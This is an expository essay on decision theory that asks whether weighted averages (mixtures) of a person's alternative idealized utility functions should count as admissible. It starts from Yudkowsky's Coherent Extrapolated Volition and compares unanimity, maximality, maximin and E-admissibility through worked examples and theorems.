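# Mixing and scaling the extrapolated utility functions of one person

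## What does it mean to mix two extrapolations of a person's values?

An extrapolation of a person's values describes what that person would want after some idealization, such as learning more or thinking for longer. The idea matters when someone acts on another person's behalf and has reason to believe that the person's stated wishes rest on a mistake. But there is more than one defensible way to idealize a person, and different ways may lead to different wants. Decision theorists describe wants with utility functions, which assign a number to each option, so two extrapolations can be averaged. If both have a claim to guide action, does a weighted average of them have one too?

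The definition of mixing can change what happens to the person, because an option can come first in the average of two extrapolations without coming first in either one.

### Fred and the two boxes

A well-known account of extrapolation comes from AI safety. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a future superintelligent AI should do what humans would ask for if they knew more, thought faster, and were already the kind of people they hope to be. The proposal concerns all of humanity, but Yudkowsky introduces it with an example about one man. According to the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, people often use the name for the idealized wants of a single person, without reference to AI.

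Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Fred's decision is A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's term, is B, because he would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was. That better-informed Fred differs so little from the real Fred that most people would say "Fred wants box B" without noticing that they had extrapolated anything.

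In a harder case, Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and asks him what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. To answer, Fred would need years of schooling, would have to settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and might have to become smarter. By then there is no longer a single answer. Yudkowsky remarks that different "Everett branches" of Fred (the parallel histories he splits into on the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics) would probably write different AIs, even though each later Fred developed from the same man through the same kind of improvement.

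In Yudkowsky's terms, an extrapolated volition has spread when it becomes unpredictable, intractable or random. For example, a man might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on quantum events or on a calculation too long to carry out. Spread differs from muddle, which is self-contradiction (he would turn the banana down if he got it and complain if he didn't), and from distance, which measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. Idealizing someone further can shrink the spread, but does not always do so. A person torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, if nicer, predictably move to Australia, but a person who has not decided what kind of person to become may carry that indecision into many later choices.

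Several extrapolations can also come from using different procedures for working out what a person wants. If one procedure gives no coherent answer, Yudkowsky thinks it acceptable, "albeit dangerous", to try more than one plausible definition of "want". He has a short list in mind, such as extrapolating further or applying the steps in a different order. These definitions don't come with probabilities, unlike the banana example, which gave odds of 30%.

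An extrapolation is *admissible* if it has a legitimate claim to guide action on the person's behalf. Yudkowsky imagines a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves, and the resulting extrapolation is not admissible. Excluding such cases leaves a set of admissible extrapolations, which may have more than one member.

What should a helper do with such a set? Yudkowsky recommends caution. Where the extrapolation does not settle on one answer, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. It should be slow to say yes and quick to hear a no. Suppose that our distant, wiser selves have an 80% probability of prizing cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow. That is a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, Yudkowsky argues, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the disorder grows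 too great, the AI does not guess: it leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts itself down in an orderly way. And where it does act, his guess is that it should satisfice, meaning that it should pick something good enough across the whole spread. (He takes some of this back within the same paper. A later passage demotes the rules about yes and no to features of a pleasant world to live in, for fear that they would make it too hard to adopt better rules.)

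All this advice takes the range of possible wishes as given. Yudkowsky does not ask whether a compromise between two of them counts as another possible wish. He is also wary of utility functions, which decision theorists would use to pose that question. "Human psychology doesn't run on utility functions", he writes, so using them already introduces some mismatch with how people decide. The warning is fair, but asking precisely about compromises requires an exact definition of a compromise, and utility functions supply one.

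### How much the numbers mean

A utility function gives higher numbers to options that the person prefers. Any numbers in the right order can represent a ranking of the options, but the differences between the numbers also matter when the person compares lotteries. A lottery is a random choice between options with stated chances. Its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its chance.

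The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. To measure where Bangkok falls between the other two, we can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that leads to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, then adjust the chances until the traveller has no preference. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the lottery is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75. Bangkok must also get 0.75, because the traveller likes it exactly as much as the lottery.

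The method goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who later proved that anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet a few conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility. One condition is completeness, the ability to compare every pair of options, and many philosophers doubt that rationality requires it.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. The second column of numbers below multiplies the first by 4 and adds 1, and the third squares the first.

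| | First scale | Times 4, plus 1 | Squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 4 | 0.5625 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Lottery (3/4 Cardiff, 1/4 Amsterdam) | 0.75 | 4 | 0.75 |

All three columns put the cities in the same order. In the first two, the lottery scores the same as Bangkok, as it should. In the third, the lottery scores higher, so the squared numbers describe a different traveller, one who would give up a sure trip to Bangkok for the gamble. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant is a *rescaling*, and it leaves the ranking of options and lotteries unchanged. Conversely, any two utility functions that agree about all options and lotteries are rescalings of each other. Rescaling also preserves the proportions between gaps in utility. Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on both of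 the first two scales, just as a temperature halfway between freezing and boiling is halfway in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

So a utility function does not fix how much anything matters in absolute terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who share all the traveller's preferences, including the 3/4. One may love the idea of going to Cardiff, while the other may see it only as the least bad option. The same utility function represents both people's preferences, so it does not capture this difference.

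### Ana's choice

Ana can take a research post abroad (A), stay and run the family clinic (B), or accept a part-time post near home (C). She has asked a friend to choose for her, and the friend wants to go by what Ana would want on reflection. Suppose there are two equally respectable ways to work this out. Both involve filling in the facts and letting Ana become more the person she wishes she were, but in opposite orders. One yields the utility function u and the other v, and both functions are admissible.

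| Option | u | v | Half u, half v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: research post abroad | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: family clinic | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C: part-time post near home | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The 0.6 in the u column means that the Ana described by u would be indifferent between C and a lottery with a 60% chance of the research post and a 40% chance of the clinic. For the Ana described by v, the two chances are swapped. Both versions of Ana think fairly well of C, but neither would choose it if A and B were available.

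The last column is a *mixture*, a weighted average of utility functions. A mixture of u and v assigns each option the value au + (1−a)v, where the weight a is a number between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, the research post gets half of 1 plus half of 0, which is 0.5. The clinic also gets 0.5, and C gets 0.6, so C comes first. For any weight a, the research post is worth a, the clinic is worth 1−a and C is worth 0.6, so C comes first whenever a is between 0.4 and 0.6, with a tie at each end of that range.

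A mixture is easy to confuse with a lottery, especially since decision theorists often call lotteries "mixtures" too. A lottery is an option that Ana's friend could choose, such as tossing a coin and sending Ana abroad if it lands heads or to the clinic if it lands tails. That coin toss is worth 0.5 under u and 0.5 under v, so both versions of Ana would rather have C. The half-and-half mixture of u and v is a third way of valuing the options, including the coin toss, rather than an option the friend could choose.

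*Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi 2006) describes a similar case, in which two allies, George and Tony, must decide jointly what to do about a war. George prefers to continue it, Tony prefers to withdraw immediately, and both rank a phased withdrawal in between. Levi sets each man's favourite option at 1 and his least favourite at 0. He calls the compromise "second best" if it scores at least 0.5 with both men, and "second worst" if it scores below 0.5 with both. Ana's part-time post is a second best. Had it scored 0.4 on both u and v, no mixture of the two would have ranked it first, because either A or B scores at least 0.5 in any mixture. George and Tony value the possible consequences alike and disagree only about how probable each one is, whereas Ana's u and v assign different values to the consequences themselves.

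We can draw each utility function as a point, with the value of A on the horizontal axis and the value of B on the vertical axis. C has the value 0.6 under both u and v, so the drawing can leave it out. The function u lies at the right-hand end of the horizontal axis, and v lies at the top of the vertical axis. Their mixtures are the points on the straight line between them, with the even mixture at the midpoint.

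A set is *convex* if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Geometrically, the straight line between any two points of the set stays within the set. A filled disc is convex, but a crescent and a pair of separate points are not, because the line between the crescent's tips, or between the two points, crosses empty space. The *convex hull* of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. If the points were nails in a board, the hull would be everything on or inside a rubber band stretched around them. The hull of u and v is the line segment between them. Adding a third extrapolation that isn't on the line through u and v makes the hull a triangle, whose interior contains the mixtures of all three. To *convexify* a set is to replace it with its convex hull.

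### Acting on a set of extrapolations

With u and v both admissible, Ana's friend needs some rule for getting from a set of utility functions to a choice.

The *unanimity rule* is to act only on an option that is best under every admissible extrapolation. No option qualifies here, since the research post is best only under u and the clinic only under v, so the friend must wait or hand the decision back. The rule is similar to Yudkowsky's advice, in a remark reproduced on LessWrong, that an AI running on an extrapolated human should act only on the parts that cohere. His satisficing is more permissive and could lead to C without any averaging. If "good enough" means better than a coin toss between the best option and the worst, C is good enough under both u and v, while A and B are each the worst option under one of them.

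*E-admissibility*, a rule that Levi formulated, permits an option only if it is best according to at least one member of the set. (Here "admissible" describes options, whereas an extrapolation is admissible if it has a claim to guide action.) If the set contains only u and v, the friend may choose A or B but not C. *Maximality* permits an option unless some single alternative is better according to every member of the set, so it permits all three. The research post beats C under u, by 1 to 0.6, but loses to it under v, by 0 to 0.6, while the clinic beats C under v and loses to it under u.

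*Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi 1999) states both of these rules for a set of utility functions, each unique only up to rescaling, so they apply to Ana without adjustment. The rules are more familiar from work on uncertain belief. Suppose a careful person is asked how probable it is that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks why the answer should be 0.75 and not 0.75001. Those who think the evidence supports no single figure represent the person's state of belief by a *credal set*, which is a set of probability functions. The set is like a committee that stands for the person, with each function giving one member's opinions.

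Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare the two rules in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, using a choice much like Ana's. One bet pays 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, another bet pays the reverse, and a third option pays 0.4 in either state. The probability of the first state can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. E-admissibility excludes the sure 0.4, because at every probability in that range one of the bets has an expected value of at least 0.5. Maximality allows it, because neither bet has an expected value above 0.4 across the whole range.

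Their credal set already contains every probability between its two ends, and much of the literature on belief uses such sets. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* describes *convex Bayesianism*, which takes the convex hull of whatever probability distributions one starts with. If one committee member puts the chance of warming at 0.2 and another at 0.6, the set also includes 0.4 and every other value between them. Levi requires every credal set to be convex, but Schervish and colleagues, including Levi, acknowledge that this requirement is controversial.

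The same dispute arises over whether Ana's set of extrapolations should include the half-and-half mixture along with u and v. If the mixture is included, C is best according to one admissible extrapolation, and the verdict on C changes under E-admissibility but not under the other two rules. A supporter of mixtures can say that someone who takes both u and v seriously has no reason to rule out what lies between them. An opponent can answer that u and v each came from idealizing Ana, and that nobody has yet described an idealization that leads to the average.

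The other question doesn't arise for the committee. Probabilities always run from 0 to 1, so its members' figures are already in the same unit, but utilities have no shared unit. If we multiply v by ten, it still describes an Ana who makes exactly the same choices, yet an even average with u now puts the clinic first. The table avoided this by setting the best option at 1 and the worst at 0 in both columns. A *normalization* is a rule of this kind, which picks one scale for each utility function so that differences in one can be compared with differences in another. It is supposed to reflect an *intertheoretic comparison*, for instance the judgment that Ana's gain from going abroad under u is as large as her gain from staying under v. We can't derive that judgment from the preferences behind u and v. Anyone who wants to add mixtures to the set therefore has to say whether forming them presupposes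 such a judgment and, if so, what could make it correct.

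## Which decisions change when mixtures are added?

Under E-admissibility, adding mixtures can change what Ana's friend may choose, but only when there are three or more options. Mixtures have no effect under the unanimity rule or maximality, so someone using either of those rules doesn't need to decide whether mixtures are admissible or look for a common scale on which to form them.

Suppose for now that u and v come with the same beliefs. Both versions of Ana agree on how likely the research post is to lead to a permanent job, or the clinic to survive, and they disagree only about how much these results are worth. (Matters are different if they disagree about facts as well.)

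### Where the two versions of Ana agree

Suppose that u and v both rank x above y, so that u(x) > u(y) and v(x) > v(y). Then for any weight a between 0 and 1,

au(x) + (1−a)v(x) > au(y) + (1−a)v(y),

because neither term on the left is smaller than its counterpart on the right, and at least one is larger. Every mixture therefore ranks x above y too. The argument also covers lotteries, since a lottery's expected utility under a mixture is the same weighted average of its expected utilities under u and v.

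The unanimity rule gives the same results for a set of utility functions and for its hull. An option that is best under both u and v is also best under all their mixtures. Conversely, an option that is best under every function in the hull is best under u and v, because the hull contains them.

Adding mixtures doesn't change which options are maximal either, because an alternative that beats an option under both u and v also beats it under every mixture of them.

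### How far a set can grow before the unanimous ranking changes

Both versions of Ana prefer C to a coin toss between A and B, but they disagree about A and C. If we record only the comparisons on which they agree, we get an incomplete ranking of the options and lotteries. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) uses this model for groups of people. In its terms, Ana "reserves judgment" between A and C.

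Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, worked out which incomplete rankings arise from sets of utility functions in this way. Their theorem, which appeared in a journal in 2004, covers infinitely many outcomes under some technical conditions. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, give the simpler version for finitely many outcomes, where a ranking has to meet four conditions:

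- Every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- If p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- If p is at least as good as q, then a 30% chance of p (with r otherwise) is at least as good as a 30% chance of q (with r otherwise), and the same holds for any other chance and any r.
- A comparison that holds all the way along a sequence of lotteries also holds at the limit.

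A ranking meets these conditions exactly when there is a convex set of utility functions such that p is ranked at least as good as q if and only if every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. The conditions are the usual ones for maximizing expected utility, but without completeness and with a slightly stronger continuity condition. If the ranking is also complete, a single function is enough.

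The proof treats the step from one lottery to another as a shift of chances, such as moving ten percentage points from A to C. By the third condition, whether a shift is an improvement doesn't depend on its size or starting point. So improvements are still improvements when we stretch them, shrink them or add them together. They form a closed convex cone, which widens from a point like a beam of light. For any shift outside the cone, a flat surface separates it from all the improvements. This surface corresponds to a utility function that counts every improvement as a gain or as no change, and the outside shift as a loss. The set of all such functions generates the ranking.

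The uniqueness part of the theorem matters more for the question about mixtures. A set of utility functions generates another closed convex cone, this time made of utility functions. To build it, we add all the constant functions, which give every option the same value, to the set. We then include every sum of non-negative multiples of these functions, along with any limits of such sums. Two sets yield the same unanimous ranking exactly when they generate the same cone. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) prove this in a very general setting in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*.

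The cone for Ana consists of all functions bu + cv + k, where b and c are zero or more and k is any constant. The half-and-half mixture is in the cone, with b = c = 0.5 and k = 0, and so is every other mixture. A function that rates A and B at 1 and C at 0 is not in the cone. If a third way of idealizing Ana led to this function, the unanimous ranking would change, because the versions of Ana would no longer all prefer C to the coin toss.

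The theorem delivers a convex set, but that is not a reason to include mixtures. The uniqueness result shows that u and v alone generate exactly the same ranking, and nothing in the ranking favours the larger set. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) interprets the members of the set as utility functions that the person regards as plausible candidates for her own, which would make the half-and-half mixture a plausible account of what Ana wants. But McCarthy and colleagues point out that the largest set that generates the ranking is the whole cone. The cone contains the constant functions, which nobody would call plausible, because according to them Ana doesn't care what happens to her.

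### When "endorse" means "good enough"

So far, under the unanimity rule, an extrapolation has endorsed only the option it ranks first. Yudkowsky's advice to satisfice suggests a weaker reading, in which an extrapolation endorses any option close enough to its best. Suppose an option is close enough if it falls short of the best by at most 10% of the gap between the best and worst available options. Ana now has four other offers.

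| Offer | u | v | Half u, half v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under u, the range is 1 and R falls short of the best by 0.1, so it just passes. It passes under v for the same reason. Under the equal mixture, R still falls short by 0.1, but the worst offers are now worth 0.5. The range is therefore only 0.5, and R fails because its shortfall is 20% of the range.

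This also happens with unequal weights. For any a strictly between 0 and 1, the worst offer is worth more than 0 under the mixture, so the range is less than 1 and a shortfall of 0.1 exceeds 10% of it. The range shrinks because the worst offer under u is different from the worst under v, and averaging gives both P and Q a value above 0. The friend could therefore accept R when considering only u and v, but not when any such mixture is added.

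A fixed allowance of 0.1 units avoids the problem. If R is within 0.1 of the best under u and under v, it is within 0.1 of the best under every mixture, because the best value under a mixture is never higher than the weighted average of the best values under u and v. However, a fixed allowance requires choosing a scale for each function first, which a percentage of the range does not.

A simpler rule is to count an option as good enough if it is at least as good as one fixed benchmark, such as Ana's present job. This compares only two options, so it needs no common scale, and an option that passes under both u and v also passes under any mixture of them. But the benchmark has to be the same for every extrapolation. If it is a coin toss between the best option and the worst, it changes when u and v disagree about which option is worst. If an offer like S were also available, Ana's part-time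 post, at 0.6, would be better than the toss under both u and v. Under the equal mixture, the toss would be worth 0.75, and the part-time post would fail.

### Compromises under E-admissibility

E-admissibility permits an option if at least one member of the set ranks it first, so a new member can add permitted options but never remove any. A contrast in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren 2012) helps to explain why this rule is sensitive to mixtures. A decision maker who acts only on unanimous rankings resembles a coalition of different people, each with a veto. Adding a mixture of two existing members doesn't change the coalition's decisions, because the mixture agrees with any ranking those two share. But a set of utility functions can also represent several selves, each corresponding to a way the person might actually choose. A mixture is then another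 self, and it may rank first an option that no existing self does.

For the same reason, a set that is good enough for describing unanimous rankings may be useless for E-admissibility. The whole cone generates the right ranking for Ana, but it includes constant functions, under which every option ties for best, so E-admissibility applied to the cone would permit every option. Evren shows that the sets in Dubra and colleagues' theorem often cause this kind of problem. Choices made by E-admissibility reveal more about the underlying set than unanimous rankings do. For beliefs, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane find in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* that such choices can distinguish any two different sets of probabilities.

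With only two options, though, adding mixtures makes no difference even here. If y has higher utility than x under both u and v, it also has higher utility under every mixture of them. So any option that is best under a mixture is already best under u or v.

With three options this no longer holds. Keep A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1), where the first number is the value under u and the second the value under v, and let a compromise have the value (x, y), with x and y between 0 and 1. Under the mixture with weight a on u, A is worth a, B is worth 1−a and the compromise is worth ax + (1−a)y. The compromise does at least as well as A if

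ax + (1−a)y ≥ a, which means a ≤ y / (1 − x + y),

and at least as well as B if

ax + (1−a)y ≥ 1 − a, which means a ≥ (1 − y) / (1 − y + x).

(The fractions make sense unless the compromise has exactly the values of A or B, in which case it is obviously best for one of them.) Some weight satisfies both conditions if and only if the lower limit is no greater than the upper one. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

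x + y ≥ 1.

For Ana's part-time post x + y is 1.2, and the limits come out at 0.4 and 0.6, as before.

Adding mixtures to rescue balanced compromises also allows some lopsided ones. For example, a compromise worth 0.9 under u and 0.2 under v is best for weights on u from about 0.47 to 0.67. It isn't a "second best" in Levi's sense, because it scores below 0.5 under v.

### Options that lose to a lottery

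The condition x + y ≥ 1 also means that no lottery between the research post and the clinic is better than the compromise for both versions of Ana. A lottery that gives her the research post with chance p and the clinic otherwise is worth p under u and 1−p under v, and these two values always add up to 1. If x + y is less than 1, some p is larger than x while 1−p is larger than y, so both versions of Ana prefer that lottery to the compromise. For example, a compromise worth 0.7 under u and 0.2 under v is worse than a lottery with a 75% chance of the research post, which is worth 0.75 and 0.25.

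This is an instance of a general result, often called Pearce's lemma. If an option is best for no mixture of the functions in a finite set, then some lottery over the other options beats it under every function in the set. The game theorist David Pearce published the result in 1984 for strategies in games, showing that a strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the opponent is always worse than some randomized strategy. The weights in a mixture correspond to the probabilities in a belief. Pearce was not the first to discover the result, as Battigalli (2026) points out in *Justifiability and Dominance*. Abraham Wald had proved a closely related theorem in statistics in the 1940s.

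The proof uses a game between two imaginary players. One defends C by naming a mixture, and the other attacks it by naming a lottery over the remaining options. The attacker's score is the value of the lottery minus the value of C, both measured by the defender's mixture. If C is not best for any mixture, an attacker who moves second can always get a positive score, because some option beats C under whatever mixture the defender names. The minimax theorem implies that the attacker does just as well moving first, provided that lotteries are allowed. So a single lottery gets a positive score against every mixture, including u and v themselves.

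The lemma applies only when the set of mixtures includes its boundary. Schervish and colleagues give an example with a convex set of probabilities that leaves out part of one edge. One of the three bets ties for best along the missing part and is best nowhere else, yet no lottery over the other two beats it throughout the set. The hull of a finite list of extrapolations always includes its boundary, so Ana's friend can rely on the lemma.

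The three bets described earlier, which Schervish and colleagues call f, g and h, correspond to A, B and a version of C worth only 0.4. Whatever the probability of the first state, either f or g is worth at least 0.5, so E-admissibility forbids h with or without the mixtures. A coin toss between f and g is always worth exactly 0.5, but under maximality this counts against h only if the toss is also an option.

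The example also separates both rules from *maximin*, which recommends the option whose lowest value across the set is highest. The lowest expected value of f is 0.25, and so is that of g, while h never falls below 0.4. Maximin therefore selects h alone, the one option that E-admissibility excludes. Like maximality, maximin gives the same answer for a set and its hull. An option's value under a mixture lies between its values under u and v, so its lowest value always occurs at one of those two. (When the members are utility functions, maximin does need a common scale, because it compares numbers that come from different functions.)

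For Ana's choice, the options that each rule permits are as follows.

| Rule | C worth 0.6, set {u, v} | C worth 0.6, hull | C worth 0.4, set {u, v} or hull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity | none | none | none |
| Maximality | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Maximin | C | C | C |
| E-admissibility | A, B | A, B, C | A, B |

### The coin-toss argument

E-admissibility forbids C when the set contains only u and v, and there is an argument that this should worry us. The rule allows the friend to choose either A or B, and with nothing to decide between them, the friend may as well toss a coin. But both versions of Ana value the toss at 0.5 and C, the part-time post, at 0.6. It seems perverse to allow the toss and forbid C when both versions prefer C.

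*Justifiable choice* (Heller 2012) turns a similar thought into an axiom, which says that a rule must permit any option that isn't inferior to a lottery over the options it already permits. E-admissibility applied to {u, v} violates this axiom because it forbids C. A lottery between A and B would beat C under both functions only if it gave A and B each a chance of more than 60%, which is impossible, so the axiom requires the rule to permit C. In a 2009 version of the paper, Heller shows that the axiom leads to a unique convex set of utility functions such that the person may choose an option exactly when it is best under at least one of them. If we accept both E-admissibility and Heller's axiom, we therefore have to accept the mixtures of u and v.

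The weak step in the argument is from "A and B are each permitted" to "a coin toss between them is permitted", which doesn't follow from E-admissibility. If we list the toss as a fourth option, neither u nor v ranks it first, so under the rule it is forbidden along with C. In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, Bradley rejects the general principle that a lottery over acceptable options must be acceptable. In Bradley's example, two bets that pay (2, −2) and (−2, 2) in two possible states can both be reasonable choices, although an even lottery between them is worth (0, 0) and is therefore worse than a bet that pays 1 in either state. *Randomization vs. selection* gives a practical reason for the same caution. People who systematically toss coins between options they cannot compare may make a series of trades that leaves them with less money for certain, and they can avoid this by deliberately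 picking one of the options.

This weakens the argument, but a version of it works without a coin. Suppose Ana knows that her friend follows the rule but has no idea whether the friend will settle on A or B. To her, the friend's decision is a lottery with roughly even chances, and both versions of her would rather have a friend who always chose C. But if Ana could predict that her friend would pick the research post, the version described by u would have no objection. The objection is to leaving the outcome open between A and B, which is not quite the same as objecting to the choice of A or the choice of B.

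### Permitting C without mixtures

Even if the argument shows that the friend may choose C, it does not show that the half-and-half mixture is admissible. Maximality permits C even when the set contains only u and v. It also forbids the coin toss when C is available, because both versions of Ana prefer C to the toss. Maximality therefore gives the verdict that the coin-toss argument was meant to support, without adding a mixture. So the argument counts against combining {u, v} with E-admissibility, and we can respond by changing either the set or the rule.

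Bradley has an independent reason for preferring maximality, which involves three bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first wins £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, the second does the reverse, and the third pays nothing either way. E-admissibility permits the third bet when only one of the others is available but forbids it when both are. Bradley finds this odd and thinks an option that is acceptable against each rival alone should still be acceptable against all of them together. Ana's choice follows the same pattern under {u, v}, since C is acceptable against A alone and against B alone but not against both.

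Making the set convex fixes Ana's case but not Bradley's, because the set of possible biases is already convex. It also doesn't help if C is worth only 0.4. A defender of E-admissibility can reply that a lottery between the two rivals is certain to beat the third option, though neither rival is on its own. In Bradley's example, an even lottery between the two risky bets is worth £2.50 whatever the bias of the coin. Bradley answers that the lottery's merits are irrelevant if it isn't one of the available options.

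So the disagreement is about a principle that Bradley calls Mixing (although it concerns lotteries, not mixtures of utility functions). According to Mixing, if we would reject an option when every lottery over the menu is available, we should also reject it when those lotteries aren't available. E-admissibility satisfies this principle, but maximality doesn't. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) shows that, among rules for choosing under uncertain belief that meet certain conditions of coherence and continuity, the ones that satisfy Mixing are exactly the ones that apply E-admissibility to some set of probabilities, which need not be convex. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) also defines E-admissibility for sets of probabilities in general, whereas Levi has his own reasons for insisting on convex sets. Mixing is thus a reason to prefer E-admissibility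 to maximality, and Heller's axiom is a reason to apply E-admissibility to the hull.

Bradley admits that maximality excludes very little. For example, suppose one bet pays £1 if the next toss of a coin lands heads, and another pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a penny regardless. Maximality permits the second bet because, thanks to the penny, it would be the better one if the coin never landed heads. E-admissibility doesn't exclude it either. Bradley concludes that we should use maximality to remove bad options, without assuming that every remaining option is a good choice. Ana's friend could then say that nothing rules C out, but would need a further reason to choose it over A and B.

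Suppose one person applies E-admissibility to the hull, and another applies maximality to u and v alone. If C is worth 0.6, they agree that the friend may choose it. If C is worth 0.4 and no coin toss is available, only the second person permits it. If the toss is available, it beats C under both u and v, so maximality excludes C as well. Schervish and colleagues, who credit the statistician Peter Walley with the result, confirm that the two rules coincide whenever the decision maker can choose any lottery over the options and the set is convex and includes its boundary. Since maximality permits the same options whether it is applied to {u, v} or to the hull, the second person can leave out the mixtures and still reach all of the first person's conclusions when every lottery is available.

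A lottery may be unacceptable even when a coin is available. Ana might resent having her career decided by a coin, which would make the toss worth less than 0.5 to both versions of her, perhaps less than 0.4. The friend then has three options and no acceptable lottery. Maximality still permits C, at 0.4, but the hull rule excludes it, because every weighting of u and v that the friend could adopt ranks either the research post or the clinic above it.

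## Why hold that every mixture is admissible?

Isaac Levi, who formulated E-admissibility, also holds that we should apply it to a convex set. He thinks that when your values conflict and you have found no good way to settle the conflict, you should suspend judgment, much as you would about an open question of fact. On his view, suspending judgment between u and v also means not ruling out any mixture of them.

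### Choosing before the conflict is settled

Jean-Paul Sartre described a son torn between devotion to his mother and commitment to the Free French. For Sartre, the son's decision resolves the conflict. Levi (1982) disagrees in *Conflict and Social Agency*. The son must act, but if he joins the Free French, he needn't believe that this was best, all things considered, and his values can conflict as much as before.

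In *Hard Choices*, Levi (1986) develops this into a theory of rational choice in which an act can be rational without being optimal. He uses "permissible" for ways of evaluating options and "admissible" for the options themselves. A moral principle, a professional duty or a personal ideal restricts how someone may evaluate the options, but rarely leaves only one way to evaluate them. The chapter *Value Structures* gives the example of Jones, who has borrowed money from Smith and can repay in cash, repay by check or not repay. A commitment to paying debts ranks both kinds of repayment above not repaying, but it doesn't rank cash against check or make them equally good.

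The 1982 paper also contains an example in which mixtures are easy to accept. Someone can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The sure million has the higher expected utility if the step from nothing to $1 million is worth more than ten times the step from $1 million to $5 million. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and of $5 million at 1, this means that $1 million has a utility above 10/11, or about 0.91. Levi thinks it absurd to demand that every rational person have a view on whether it does. An even mixture of 0.85 and 0.95 gives 0.9, and it would be odd for someone who takes both of those values seriously to rule out 0.9.

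The economist Maurice Allais, who devised the example, paired it with a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Both choices depend on the same ratio of ten to one. Yet Allais reported that prudent people mostly take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No single utility function makes both of these strictly best. Levi suggests that such people may be undecided about the ratio and settle each choice by something else, such as how bad the worst result is, so that they choose the sure million without preferring it.

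Levi sees no relevant difference between a conflict about money and the son's moral conflict. That may be right if the point is only that people can choose rationally without resolving either one. But the person facing the gamble is unsure of a number, so it is natural to include the values between two candidates. It is less clear that the son, who is torn between two loyalties, is also undecided about everything in between.

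### George and Tony

Levi's 2006 paper gives a fuller argument, using the allies George and Tony. They agreed until Tony became more pessimistic about the war and revised his probabilities, so their expected utilities now differ.

| Option | George | Tony |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay the course | 1 | 0 |
| Phased withdrawal | x | y |
| Withdraw immediately | 0 | 1 |

They have to act together, perhaps with no chance to inquire further. Levi recommends that each of them retreat, at least for the sake of argument, to a shared position and take both sets of probabilities seriously. If that position contains only those two sets, E-admissibility forbids phased withdrawal whatever x and y are, even if both are 0.99. An average of the two sets, with weight a on George's, would give phased withdrawal a value of ax + (1−a)y, which might be the highest of the three options.

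Levi thinks the shared position should include averages because probability judgments are neither true nor false. The case would be different if George were certain of one claim and Tony of another, and they agreed that exactly one was true. An open-minded position would then include only those two possibilities. Levi supports his view with an argument from the statistician Leonard Savage. Suppose we gave George's probabilities a 30% chance of being correct and Tony's a 70% chance. Our own probability for any event would then be 0.3 times George's figure plus 0.7 times Tony's. That is a definite opinion, so we would no longer be suspending judgment. Suspending judgment between George and Tony therefore can't consist in wondering which of them is correct, and we lose the reason for thinking that one of them must be.

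Levi extends this account to value judgments and also requires sets of utility functions to be convex, so the account applies to Ana. When people disagree about both facts and values, he averages the probabilities and the utilities separately. He accepts that there are facts about people's attitudes, so it can be true that a certain way of idealizing Ana leads to u. But he would deny that endorsing u as a guide to action is true or false. Someone who regards u and v as rival guesses about what Ana really wants will reject that, and can insist that at most one is right.

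### What a compromise ranking has to look like

Levi also appeals to the fact that every mixture preserves the comparisons that u and v share. To get from this to convexity, he must assume both that a function belongs in the set only if it preserves these comparisons and that every function that preserves them belongs in the set. A theorem proved by the economist John Harsanyi explains why only u, v and their mixtures preserve them.

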